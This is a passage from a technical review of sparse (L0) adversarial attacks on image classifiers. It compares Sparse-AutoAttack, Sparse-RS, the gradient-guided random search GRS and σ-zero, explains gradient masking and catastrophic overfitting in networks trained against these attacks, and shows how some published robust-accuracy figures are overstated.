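Sparse-AutoAttack runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient, then Sparse-RS. Each attack gets up to 10,000 iterations on each image that the earlier attacks failed to break. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls this ensemble the current evaluation standard and gives its maximum as 70,000 forward passes per image. Each version of Sparse-PGD uses up to 30,000, counting a gradient computation as two extra passes, and Sparse-RS uses up to 10,000.

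The ensemble is simpler than AutoAttack and L1-AutoAttack. Zhong and Liu left out momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next), adaptive step sizes and AutoAttack's scale-independent loss because none of them made the attack stronger under L0. They also left out targeted attacks because, for the same total number of gradient computations, one long untargeted run did better than several shorter targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, splitting 10,000 iterations among nine wrong labels would leave about 1,100 for each.

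The published description of Sparse-PGD differs slightly from the code. Zhong and Liu specify cross-entropy as the loss, but according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the official evaluation script uses an adaptive loss, which switches from cross-entropy to the margin once the true class's lead falls below 0.5. Anyone comparing results from the ensemble should check which loss the testers used.

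### The retest at 20 pixels

Zhong and Liu trained two CIFAR-10 networks on PGD₀, one with plain adversarial training and one with TRADES, which also penalizes a network for giving different predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image. They attacked both on all 10,000 test images, except that CornerSearch ran on 1,000. These are the robust accuracies at k = 20:

| Attack | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
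|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| SparseFool | 62.8% | 85.1% |
| PGD₀ | 56.0% | 61.1% |
| SAIF | 47.9% | 67.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 21.6% | 37.9% |
| CornerSearch | 16.5% | 24.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.9% | 27.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 2.4% | 4.5% |

SAIF is an older attack that also separates values from a mask but updates them by a different rule. SparseFool searches for a small change without limiting the number of pixels, so Zhong and Liu had to cut its results down to 20 pixels afterwards. They report that this weakens it drastically, so its scores mean little here.

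Sparse-RS alone came within half a percentage point of the ensemble's robust accuracy on both networks. The two versions of Sparse-PGD together broke only about 50 images that it missed on the first network and 40 on the second. They mainly saved time by leaving Sparse-RS fewer images to attack. On the plainly trained network, the unprojected version reduced the 7,750 correctly classified images to 2,160, and the projected version then left at most 990. Either version alone was still enough to show that PGD₀'s figures were far too high.

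PGD₀'s high figures are not explained by a lack of computation. Zhong and Liu gave it 300 iterations and five restarts, and ran one untargeted attack and one targeted attack for each of the nine most likely wrong labels. If each of these ten attacks had five restarts, PGD₀ took up to 15,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 10,000 for each version of Sparse-PGD. They also made its steps four times as long as those in Croce and Hein's training.

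PGD₀ is a weak attack on most robust networks, but it did especially badly on the two trained on it. For the ten networks in the retest trained against L∞, L2 or L1 attacks, robust accuracy was 11 to 23 points higher under PGD₀ than under the ensemble. For the two trained on PGD₀, it was 54 and 57 points higher. At least 30 points of each of these two gaps therefore seem to come from the networks adapting to PGD₀ during training.

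Both networks also had lower robust accuracy under the ensemble than any of those ten, which were not trained on L0 attacks and had accuracies from 4.9% to 16.9%. Some of the ten are larger or had extra training data, but the two trained against L1 attacks have the same architecture as the PGD₀ networks, a PreActResNet-18, and they reached 16.8% and 16.9%.

### Other budgets and larger images

Catastrophic overfitting can depend on the random seed, so two failed networks could be bad luck. Zhong and Liu trained eight more on PGD₀, for other budgets and datasets:

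| Dataset | k | Training | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | plain | 66.1% | 16.1% | 33.5% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | TRADES | 72.1% | 14.0% | 37.9% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | plain | 62.9% | 6.1% | 19.4% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | TRADES | 63.6% | 7.2% | 31.4% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | plain | 29.9% | 7.1% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
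| CIFAR-100 | 10 | TRADES | 46.3% | 10.5% | 24.5% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 200 | plain | 37.4% | 6.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| GTSRB | 600 | plain | 59.8% | 37.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, which Zhong and Liu enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. PGD₀ overstated robust accuracy by more than 23 points on every network.

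Sparse-RS was the strongest single attack on all the CIFAR networks, but on the larger GTSRB images it left 37.6% robust accuracy, while projected Sparse-PGD left 0%. With 50,176 pixels instead of 1,024, 10,000 random proposals cover much less of the search space, and the gradient is a better guide. Testing only with Sparse-RS, the best attack in the CIFAR-10 retest, would have badly overestimated the traffic-sign network's robustness.

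### Does the original figure still stand?

A tester who ran only PGD₀ on Zhong and Liu's own network would have reported 56.0% robustness, but no one had claimed that figure for a defense. Zhong and Liu kept Croce and Hein's training settings but used a different architecture, and they did not attack the original network.

At k = 10, CornerSearch left 46.0% robust accuracy on Croce and Hein's network and 20.7% on the plainly trained network in the retest. Zhong and Liu ran CornerSearch with 3,000 draws per ranking, three times as many as Croce and Hein used in their main comparison of attacks, but this probably explains only part of the 25-point gap. PGD₀ training seems to have given the smaller network some robustness that the PreActResNet-18 did not get. Outsiders can't easily study the retrained networks to find out why, because the checkpoints that Zhong, Huang and Liu advertise with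 their code are of networks trained with their own method.

The figure of 46.0% is still probably too high. Zhong and Liu ran both CornerSearch and Sparse-AutoAttack on fourteen adversarially trained networks at k = 10, and robust accuracy was 3 to 17 points lower under Sparse-AutoAttack. If Croce and Hein's network behaved like those, its robust accuracy would be between 29% and 43%, still at least twice their L2-trained network's 13.8% under CornerSearch. Croce and Hein's ranking of the four networks could therefore be correct, even though training on PGD₀ failed on every network in the retest.

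## Models trained against Sparse-PGD and why gradients mislead attacks on them

After PGD₀ training failed, Zhong and Liu trained networks against their own stronger attack, Sparse-PGD. They call the networks sAT when trained with plain adversarial training and sTRADES when trained with TRADES. On CIFAR-10 at k = 20, sTRADES had 61.7% robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack and sAT had 36.2%. No other network they tested exceeded 16.9%.

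The training attack runs for 20 steps per image, and the results depend heavily on its settings. Zhong and Liu let it change 120 pixels, six times the test budget. With a training budget of 20 pixels, sTRADES reached only 34.0%. For each batch, they also choose at random between the projected and unprojected gradients. Networks trained with only one of the two reached 41.5% and 39.4%.

### A score that rests on one attack

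These are the robust accuracies at k = 20 on the full test set, except that CornerSearch ran on 1,000 images:

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 89.8% |
| PGD₀ | 78.0% | 86.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 75.9% | 84.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 75.3% | 81.7% |
| CornerSearch | 52.1% | 69.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 36.2% | 61.7% |

Testing only with Sparse-PGD, the attack used in training, would have overstated the robust accuracy of sTRADES by 20 points and of sAT by 39. Both black-box attacks did better than every white-box attack, and Zhong and Liu themselves call this gradient masking.

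On these two networks, the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble is barely stronger than Sparse-RS alone. Of the 10,000 images, the two versions of Sparse-PGD broke only about 10 that Sparse-RS missed on sTRADES, and almost none on sAT. The claimed figures therefore depend on a single random search with 10,000 queries per image. Zhong and Liu note that Sparse-RS has not converged at that point, so a longer or better search would probably lower the figures.

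### Training with a single step

Training sTRADES takes 5.5 hours on CIFAR-10 and 359 hours on ImageNet-100. To speed up training, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhong, Huang and Liu, cut the training attack from 20 steps to one. Accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack then fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

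sAT collapsed through catastrophic overfitting. One network trained this way classified 77.5% of clean images correctly and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, so the attack had made the images easier to classify.

In L∞ and L2 training, catastrophic overfitting usually happens because the single step is too long and jumps over adversarial examples closer to the original. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by shrinking the one-step attack's changes. At 20% of full size, accuracy was still 69.1%, so the size of the changes was not the main problem. The attack was choosing the wrong pixels, almost none of which Sparse-AutoAttack used. Most existing remedies do not correct the choice of pixels. Of the eight they tried, six left less than 10% robust accuracy, including GradAlign with 0.0%, and the best left 51.9%.

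Training with 20 steps can also collapse. The original sAT attack stops as soon as it fools the network, and 20-step training overfitted when Zhong and colleagues removed this rule.

### What loss smoothing changes

Zhong and colleagues trace part of the problem to an uneven training loss. A tiny change in the network's weights can make an entirely different set of pixels the worst to perturb, which makes the training gradient jump. With a training budget of 120 pixels, or 360 channel values, two allowed perturbations can differ by a total of 720, compared with at most 48 under an L1 training budget of 24.

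They smooth the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace "100% cat" with a running average of the network's own earlier predictions. A trade-off loss combines the loss on the attacked image with the loss on the clean one, and TRADES already does a version of this. They also add random sparse noise to the training images. These are the robust accuracies after one-step training:

| Added to one-step training | sAT | sTRADES |
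|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Soft labels | 29.3% | 61.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 63.0% |

The network with 63.0%, which they call Fast-LS-l0, took only 0.8 hours to train. Soft labels and noise also improved 20-step training:

| Network | Clean | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
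| sAT, soft labels and noise | 80.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES, soft labels and noise | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

Most of the gain for sAT came from the soft labels. An earlier version of the same work, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), reports 55.5% for 20-step sAT with soft labels and no noise.

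The gap between Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS also shrank, from 39 points to 14 on sAT and from 20 to 6 on sTRADES. On Fast-LS-l0 it was only 2 points, and at least 2.4% of the images withstood Sparse-RS but not Sparse-PGD. The figures for the smoothed networks therefore depend less on a single attack. These networks lost 4 to 8 points of clean accuracy in 20-step training.

### Proposals and acceptance rules

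*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, published in November 2026, explains why Sparse-RS can succeed where Sparse-PGD fails. The paper treats every L0 attack as a search that repeatedly proposes a new set of pixels and colours, then accepts or rejects it. Sparse-PGD takes its proposals from the gradient and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only those that lower its loss.

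Accepting everything is safe only if the gradient predicts the effect of a full pixel change well. After a fraction t of a change v, the pixel's gradient has changed by at most λt‖v‖, where λ is the maximum rate at which the gradient varies with the pixel's colour. Integrating this along the whole change bounds the error in the predicted margin by λ‖v‖²/2. Each channel can change by at most 1, so ‖v‖² is at most 3 for a colour pixel, and the error is at most 3λ/2.

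If λ = 0.2, the error can be as large as 0.3. A predicted fall of 0.5 then means a real fall of at least 0.2, but a predicted fall of 0.25 could be a real rise of up to 0.05.

### How often the gradient is right

λ is hard to determine for a real network, so the paper measures the gradient's reliability directly. A test search ran on each network and paused before its 1,000th step. On 64 images that it had not yet broken, the test tried adding each unused pixel in the colour the gradient favoured, and compared the predicted changes in the margin with the true ones. It did the same for removing each pixel already in use.

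| Measurement | sAT | sTRADES | Nine other robust CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predicted and true effect, adding a pixel | −0.29 | −0.13 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, adding a pixel | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.11 to 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, removing a pixel | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Favoured colour was the best of the eight extreme colours | 13% | 11% | 26% to 36% |

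On sAT and sTRADES, the gradient is no more useful for choosing a colour than a random guess, which would find the best one 12.5% of the time. It is worse than random for choosing which pixels to change, because the pixels it ranks highest tend to help the attack less than the others.

The measurements cover only images that had survived up to that point, which could make the gradient look worse than it is on a typical image. But even before step 100, the search already accepted gradient-guided swaps on these two networks only 0.6 times as often as Sparse-RS's random ones. An attacker could try to exploit the negative correlation by favouring the pixels that the gradient ranks low, but the paper does not test this.

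### Seventy million tries or three hundred

The acceptance rule matters most when the gradient is useless. In the paper's example, an image has 1,024 pixels and k = 20. Fifty of the pixels are helpful, and the attack succeeds once its set includes any ten of them. If the gradient carries no information about which pixels are helpful, each set that an accept-everything attack tries will work with a probability of at most

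C(20, 10) · (50/1024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

so it needs about 70 million tries. A greedy attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help. The expected number of steps is

Σ 20 · 1004 / ((20 − j)(50 − j)) ≈ 300,

where j, the number of helpful pixels found so far, runs from 0 to 9. This is the same waiting-time formula that Croce and colleagues derived for Sparse-RS. The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps and the tenth about 45. The greedy attack is so much faster because it keeps every helpful pixel it finds, while the other attack has to find ten at once.

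The example assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up. Real networks come close to this, at least for single swaps. The effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 or more with the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing the other.

### GRS, rule by rule

The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient for proposals and the loss for acceptance. Like Sparse-RS, it starts with k random pixels in random colours and swaps fewer pixels per step as it goes on. At k = 20 it swaps 16 at first. It follows five rules:

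1. Keep the new picture only if the margin has actually fallen.
2. Draw the pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for those the gradient ranks highly. The probability is proportional to e^(z/4), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's predicted benefit exceeds the average.
3. Draw the pixels to remove in a similar way, favouring those that seem to contribute least, but use e^z and so follow the ranking more closely.
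4. Set each channel of a new pixel to 1 if the gradient predicts that raising it will lower the margin, and to 0 otherwise. Spend no further steps on adjusting colours.
5. After proposing to add or remove a pixel, do not propose it again until the search accepts a move. The gradient stays the same until then, so the search would otherwise keep returning to the same few pixels. If too few pixels are left, clear the list.

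Rule 2 only mildly favors high-scoring pixels, which limits the damage from a misleading gradient. A pixel two standard deviations above average is 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as an average one, compared with 7.4 times with e^z. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the useful pixels rank half a standard deviation below average, rule 2 still draws a useful pixel at least e^(−0.5/4 − 1/32) ≈ 86% as often as a uniform draw would. With e^z, the lower bound is 37%.

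Rule 3 suits ImageNet networks, where the ranking of pixels to remove is much more reliable than the ranking of pixels to add. On sTRADES, it does worse than random choice. Removing a pixel chosen by the rule raises the margin by 0.336 on average, compared with 0.221 for a random pixel.

### The retest with GRS

GRS attacked both networks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images at k = 20. Sparse-AutoAttack ran on the same images, so its figures differ slightly from those for the full test set.

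| | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, Sparse-AutoAttack | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Robust accuracy, GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| Robust accuracy, both combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |
| Images broken only by Sparse-AutoAttack | 58 | 33 |
| Images broken only by GRS | 66 | 100 |

On sTRADES, GRS is significantly stronger than the ensemble. On sAT the two are equally strong but break different images, and combining them shows that the ensemble also overestimated robust accuracy there, by at least 3.3 points.

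GRS uses less compute than the ensemble, with at most 30,000 forward passes per image compared with the ensemble's 70,000. On three other CIFAR-10 networks, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while running all three members of the ensemble on every image took 527 to 699.

More computation lowers the figures further. An earlier version of GRS, about as strong as the current one on CIFAR-10, ran for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000, which took almost the same amount of computation as the full ensemble. It left sTRADES at 55.3%, below the combined figures for that model, and sAT at 32.1%, close to the combined figures.

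### Which parts of GRS matter

The paper also removed parts of the attack one at a time. These are the results on sTRADES:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRS | 58.0% |
| GRS, accepting every proposal | 87.2% |
| GRS without rule 5 | 62.0% |
| Earlier version of GRS | 58.0% |
| Earlier version, pixels drawn uniformly | 59.1% |
| Earlier version, random extreme colours | 60.3% |
| Earlier version, no use of the gradient | 61.8% |

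Greedy acceptance matters by far the most. On the five CIFAR-10 tests in this comparison, accepting every proposal instead raised robust accuracy by 11.5 to 29.2 points, which made GRS even weaker than Sparse-PGD on sTRADES. Rule 5 lowered robust accuracy by 4 points on sTRADES, perhaps because it stops the search from repeatedly following misleading gradients, but it made little difference on the other four tests.

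Using the gradient still lowered the figure for sTRADES by 3.8 points, although the measurements suggest it should not have helped at all. The paper does not explain this. The measurements are averages, so they could hide images on which the gradient is useful. They also stop at step 1,000, while the attack runs for 10,000 steps.

GRS does not replace the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble on every network. On an L2-trained ResNet-18 at k = 20, robust accuracy was 6.4% under GRS and 4.7% under the ensemble. The ensemble broke 50 images that GRS missed, and 15 broke only under GRS. Gradients are more reliable on this network, and unprojected Sparse-PGD alone reduced robust accuracy to 5.8%. The earlier version of GRS still left 5.6% after 23,000 steps.

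### Patches that fit the same budget

Zhong and Liu's own paper contains a stronger result against their claim than GRS does. They extended Sparse-AutoAttack to change small square patches, and tested it on networks trained against changes to scattered pixels. Two 3-by-3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so every successful attack with them is also a valid L0 attack at k = 20, although the paper presents patches as an unseen type of change. On ImageNet-100, two 10-by-10 patches cover at most 200 pixels, which is the L0 budget they used there.

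| Network | L0 budget | Scattered pixels | Two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 61.7% | 46.7% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | 200 | 61.2% | 10.0% |

If both columns describe the same networks, the true L0 robust accuracy is at most 46.7% for sTRADES and 10.0% for the ImageNet-100 network. The clean accuracies match in both cases, but for CIFAR-10 this doesn't settle whether the networks are the same, because the sTRADES network that Zhong and Liu trained for k = 10 has the same clean accuracy as the one for k = 20.

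The patch results also suggest that gradients can help attacks on sTRADES. With 3-by-3 patches, projected Sparse-PGD left 46.9% robust accuracy and the patch version of Sparse-RS left 65.5%, so the gradient attack was much stronger. It changed colours in steps of 0.0125 instead of 0.25. When Zhong and Liu used the larger step with a single 5-by-5 patch, robust accuracy rose from 26.7% to 58.1%. For scattered pixels, they compared step sizes only on an L1-trained network and tried none below 0.0625. Step size may therefore explain part of Sparse-PGD's failure on sTRADES, which testers could check by running it with smaller steps.

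Training on Sparse-PGD still worked far better on CIFAR-10 than training on PGD₀, which gave robust accuracies of 2.4% and 4.5% at the same budget. The 61.7% claimed for sTRADES is too high. Its robust accuracy is 56.3% on the sample tested with GRS and the ensemble together, 55.3% under the longer search, and probably 46.7% under the patches. sTRADES may well be the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks in Zhong and Liu's tests, as claimed, since even 46.7% is far above 16.9%, the most that the best network trained without L0 attacks could have. But 46.7% is also only an upper bound, because some images that withstood the patches may fail when the attacker changes scattered pixels. The smoothed networks' scores of 61.0% to 65.5% need the same checks, since they come from Sparse-AutoAttack with scattered pixels.

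## One CIFAR-10 model measured by ten L0 attacks

In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with extra images from a diffusion model (an image generator), to withstand L∞ changes of up to 8/255. It classifies 92.4% of clean test images correctly. They never claimed that it resists L0 attacks, and nobody trained it to defeat any particular one, so it is useful for testing how much an L0 figure depends on the attack. At k = 20, its robust accuracy is 49.4% under one published attack and 3.1% under another, though the two were measured on different sets of test images.

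### Results on the full test set

Zhong and Liu ran seven attacks and their Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble on this network at three budgets. They used all 10,000 test images, except that CornerSearch ran on 1,000:

| Attack | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 68.7% | 57.9% | 49.4% |
| SAIF | 62.5% | 49.4% | 38.5% |
| CornerSearch | 38.7% | 34.8% | 32.6% |
| PGD₀ | 52.7% | 38.5% | 26.9% |
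| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 37.4% | 24.0% | 15.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 31.2% | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 23.7% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 22.6% | 11.6% | 5.9% |

SparseFool's figures are again of little use, because it does not search within a pixel limit. SAIF does search within one, using the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which at each step uses the gradient to choose an extreme point of the allowed set and moves towards it. Zhong and Liu ran SAIF for three times its original number of iterations and found that it still got stuck.

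The ranking of the attacks also depends on the budget. CornerSearch is 14 points stronger than PGD₀ at k = 10 and almost 6 points weaker at k = 20. Doubling the budget lowered the robust accuracy it measured by only 6 points, probably because CornerSearch draws all its pixels from the same short lists of one-pixel changes and never refines the combinations it draws.

### Results on 1,000 images

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the same network at k = 20 on 1,000 of the test images, with three attacks that Zhong and Liu did not run:

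| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 48.2% |
| PGD₀ | 25.7% |
| σ-zero | 18.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 14.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 8.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 5.8% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5.2% |
| GRS | 3.1% |

Four attacks and the ensemble appear in both tables, and their figures are 0.7 to 1.2 points lower on the smaller set of images. The choice of images therefore matters far less here than the choice of attack.

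GreedyPixel sets pixels one at a time, in an order it computes once from the gradient at the clean image. To keep it within the budget, the testers limited it to the first 20 pixels in that order, so it could not correct a poor ranking.

The gradient-guided random search (GRS) broke 26 images that the ensemble missed, while the ensemble broke 5 that GRS missed. Even 3.1% is too high an estimate of robust accuracy, because the earlier version of GRS left 2.5% after 23,000 steps, and combining that run with the ensemble leaves 2.3%.

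### How σ-zero counts changes smoothly

*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) describes a minimum-norm attack that looks for the fewest changed values, and presents it as the strongest sparse attack. Its figure of 18.8% in the second table is therefore surprising.

The number of changed values has no useful gradient. A value counts as 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it has changed at all, however slightly. σ-zero replaces this count with a smooth one,

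Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to value i and σ is 0.001. The slope shows how strongly the smooth count pulls a change back towards zero:

| Size of the change | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.47 | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.02 |

The pull is strong on small changes and almost absent on large ones, so minimizing the count tends to produce a few large changes.

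The attack minimizes this count, divided by the number of values in the image, plus a loss based on the true class's lead over the best other class. The loss is zero once the label is wrong, which leaves only the count to reduce. Carlini and Wagner's attack needs a search for the constant that balances the two aims, and σ-zero does not. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and scale it so that its largest entry is 1.
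2. Take a step of size η against the gradient and clip the picture to the image box. η starts at 1 and shrinks over the run.
3. Reset every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3, to zero.
4. If the picture fools the network, raise τ by 0.01·η to remove more changes. Otherwise, lower it by the same amount.
5. Remember the successful picture with the fewest changed values, and repeat.

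In the four-pixel picture used for PGD₀, the first iteration goes like this:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Scaled step | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.67 | 0.17 |
| Change after clipping | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| Change after the threshold | 0.33 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

PGD₀ got stuck on pixel 2, but σ-zero drops it at once, because clipping leaves a change of only 0.1.

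The attack needs the threshold to keep the number of changed values small. On one CIFAR-10 network, it changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values with the threshold and 3,070 without it, because the smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes in place. Adapting the threshold during the run mattered much less. With the threshold τ fixed, the median was still 32, and the share of images broken by changing at most 50 values fell from 73.0% to 71.7%.

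### What its designers claimed

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other attacks on 18 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It needed fewer changes than every other minimum-norm attack. On the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein trained against L1-APGD, for example, σ-zero changed a median of 32 values, while FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, changed 52. Cinà and colleagues also report that σ-zero beat the fixed-budget attacks PGD₀, Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD in 17 of 18 configurations.

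That count looks generous. In the paper's own tables, another attack is ahead on five of the twelve MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 24 features, but always by less than a point. The claim is better supported on ImageNet, where σ-zero led on all six networks at both 100 and 150 features.

These losses are much smaller than σ-zero's loss on Wang and colleagues' network, where it left more than three times as many images unbroken as Sparse-RS. The two comparisons differ in several ways that could explain the difference.

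### Iterations, budgets and channels

Cinà and colleagues' main tests allowed 1,000 iterations for σ-zero and 2,000 queries for Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. This was too short for the random search. On an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, they later allowed five times as much computation, again at 24 features:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, short run | Robust accuracy, long run |
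|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 22.9% | 19.1% |
| Sparse-RS | 27.5% | 17.1% |

Sparse-RS gained much more from the longer run and overtook σ-zero, so part of σ-zero's original lead came from the short limit. But a lack of iterations cannot explain σ-zero's 18.8% on Wang and colleagues' network, where it ran for 10,000 iterations.

σ-zero also ran there without a budget, and the testers counted an image as broken if the final picture had at most 20 changed pixels. Looking for the smallest change is not a handicap in itself, because an ideal minimum-norm attack would break every image that any fixed-budget attack can break. Cinà and colleagues also ran σ-zero both with and without a rule to stop once it met the budget. On the six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in their main comparison, the success rate at 24 features differed by at most 0.6 points.

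The counting rule is a more likely cause. σ-zero minimizes the number of changed channels, but the test allowed up to 20 changed pixels, which contain 60 channels. Suppose the attack finds one successful picture with 45 changed channels in 15 pixels and another with 21 changed channels in 21 pixels. It returns the second because fewer channels changed, even though only the first would pass the test.

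If so, σ-zero should gain little from a budget that counts pixels, while attacks designed for pixels should gain a lot. Cinà and colleagues tested an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network by Jiang and colleagues, as did Zhong and Liu, and their results show such a gain for the pixel attacks. With 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS left 45.2% robust accuracy at 24 features and 24.6% at 20 pixels. Projected Sparse-PGD left 46.6% at 24 features and 18.1% at 20 pixels, although it had twice as many iterations in the pixel test.

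For σ-zero, the feature tests and the pixel tests used different CIFAR-10 networks. The feature tests did include another L∞-trained WideResNet-28-10, by Xu and colleagues:

| Attack | Xu and colleagues' network, 24 features | Wang and colleagues' network, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| Sparse-RS | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 32.0% | 14.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 33.6% | 8.7% |

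σ-zero goes from first place to last, and its own figure barely changes. The networks differ, and so do the iteration limits for all but Sparse-RS, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive. A direct test would be to change σ-zero so that its smooth count treats the three channels of a pixel as one unit and it keeps the picture with the fewest changed pixels.

### Why σ-zero does well on some ImageNet networks

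Results on ImageNet at k = 50 seem to contradict this explanation, because the mismatch between channels and pixels is the same there. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured robust accuracy of 6.9% under σ-zero and 6.7% under GRS on a ResNet-50 by Wong and colleagues, and 8.1% and 7.7% on one by Salman and colleagues. Neither difference is significant, and σ-zero was stronger on both networks than any single attack in the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble.

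However, the mismatch only matters for images that need more than k changed channels. An image with 50 changed channels has at most 50 changed pixels, so it meets a limit of 50 under either rule. When Cinà and colleagues tested Wong and colleagues' network, σ-zero reduced robust accuracy to 8.6% at 50 channels, so the extra channels could have helped on few images.

On an ImageNet XCiT, a type of transformer, σ-zero left 34.9% robust accuracy at 50 channels. The extra channels could help an attack on many more images there, and σ-zero fell behind GRS when the budget counted pixels, leaving 37.2% compared with 26.4%. These results fit the counting explanation and are evidence against the idea that minimum-norm attacks are generally weak at a fixed budget.

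### AttackBench's rankings

A benchmark could settle such disputes by running every attack under the same conditions. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. *AttackBench* and σ-zero share three authors.

AttackBench scores an attack over all budgets instead of choosing one. It plots robust accuracy against the budget and measures the area A under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. It then builds a reference curve by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any tested attack found. If A* is the area under that curve, ρ the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the reference reaches 0%, the score is

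(ρ·ε₀ − A)/(ρ·ε₀ − A*).

An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%. The final score is the average over the networks.

Under L0, σ-zero ranked first on both datasets, scoring 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, FMN came second with 85.3%, followed by VFGA, which adds random noise to selected values, with 80.2%. PGD₀ scored 66.7%, and PDPGD, a primal-dual gradient attack, scored 39.3%.

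The benchmark includes only these five L0 attacks. It leaves out Sparse-RS because it covers only gradient-based attacks, and it also lacks Sparse-PGD. σ-zero's 98.4% therefore means that it nearly matched the best of five attacks, including itself. It does not show how σ-zero compares with Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD, which both beat it on Wang and colleagues' network.

An attack can also score high despite a sizable gap at one budget. Suppose a network labels every clean image correctly, the hardest image needs 200 changes, and the reference needs 15 on average. An attack that needs 18 on average, or 20% more, would still score (200 − 18)/(200 − 15) = 98.4%.

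The L1 ranking is closer. PDPGD led L1-APGD on CIFAR-10 by 93.2% to 90.9%, and L1-APGD led on ImageNet by 98.0% to 97.3%. The software mattered more than the choice between these two attacks, since the ART library's version of L1-APGD scored only about 26% on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues traced this low score to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets.

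### A different network, a different best attack

The ranking of L0 attacks depends on the network. The table below adds two CIFAR-10 networks to the L∞-trained one: an XCiT trained against L∞ attacks and a WideResNet-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained against L2 attacks. All results use k = 20 and 1,000 images per network.

| Attack | Wang and colleagues, L∞ | XCiT, L∞ | Wang and colleagues, L2 |
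|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 25.7% | 23.4% | 29.5% |
| σ-zero | 18.8% | 28.3% | 37.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 14.2% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 8.7% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 5.8% | 16.3% | 13.5% |
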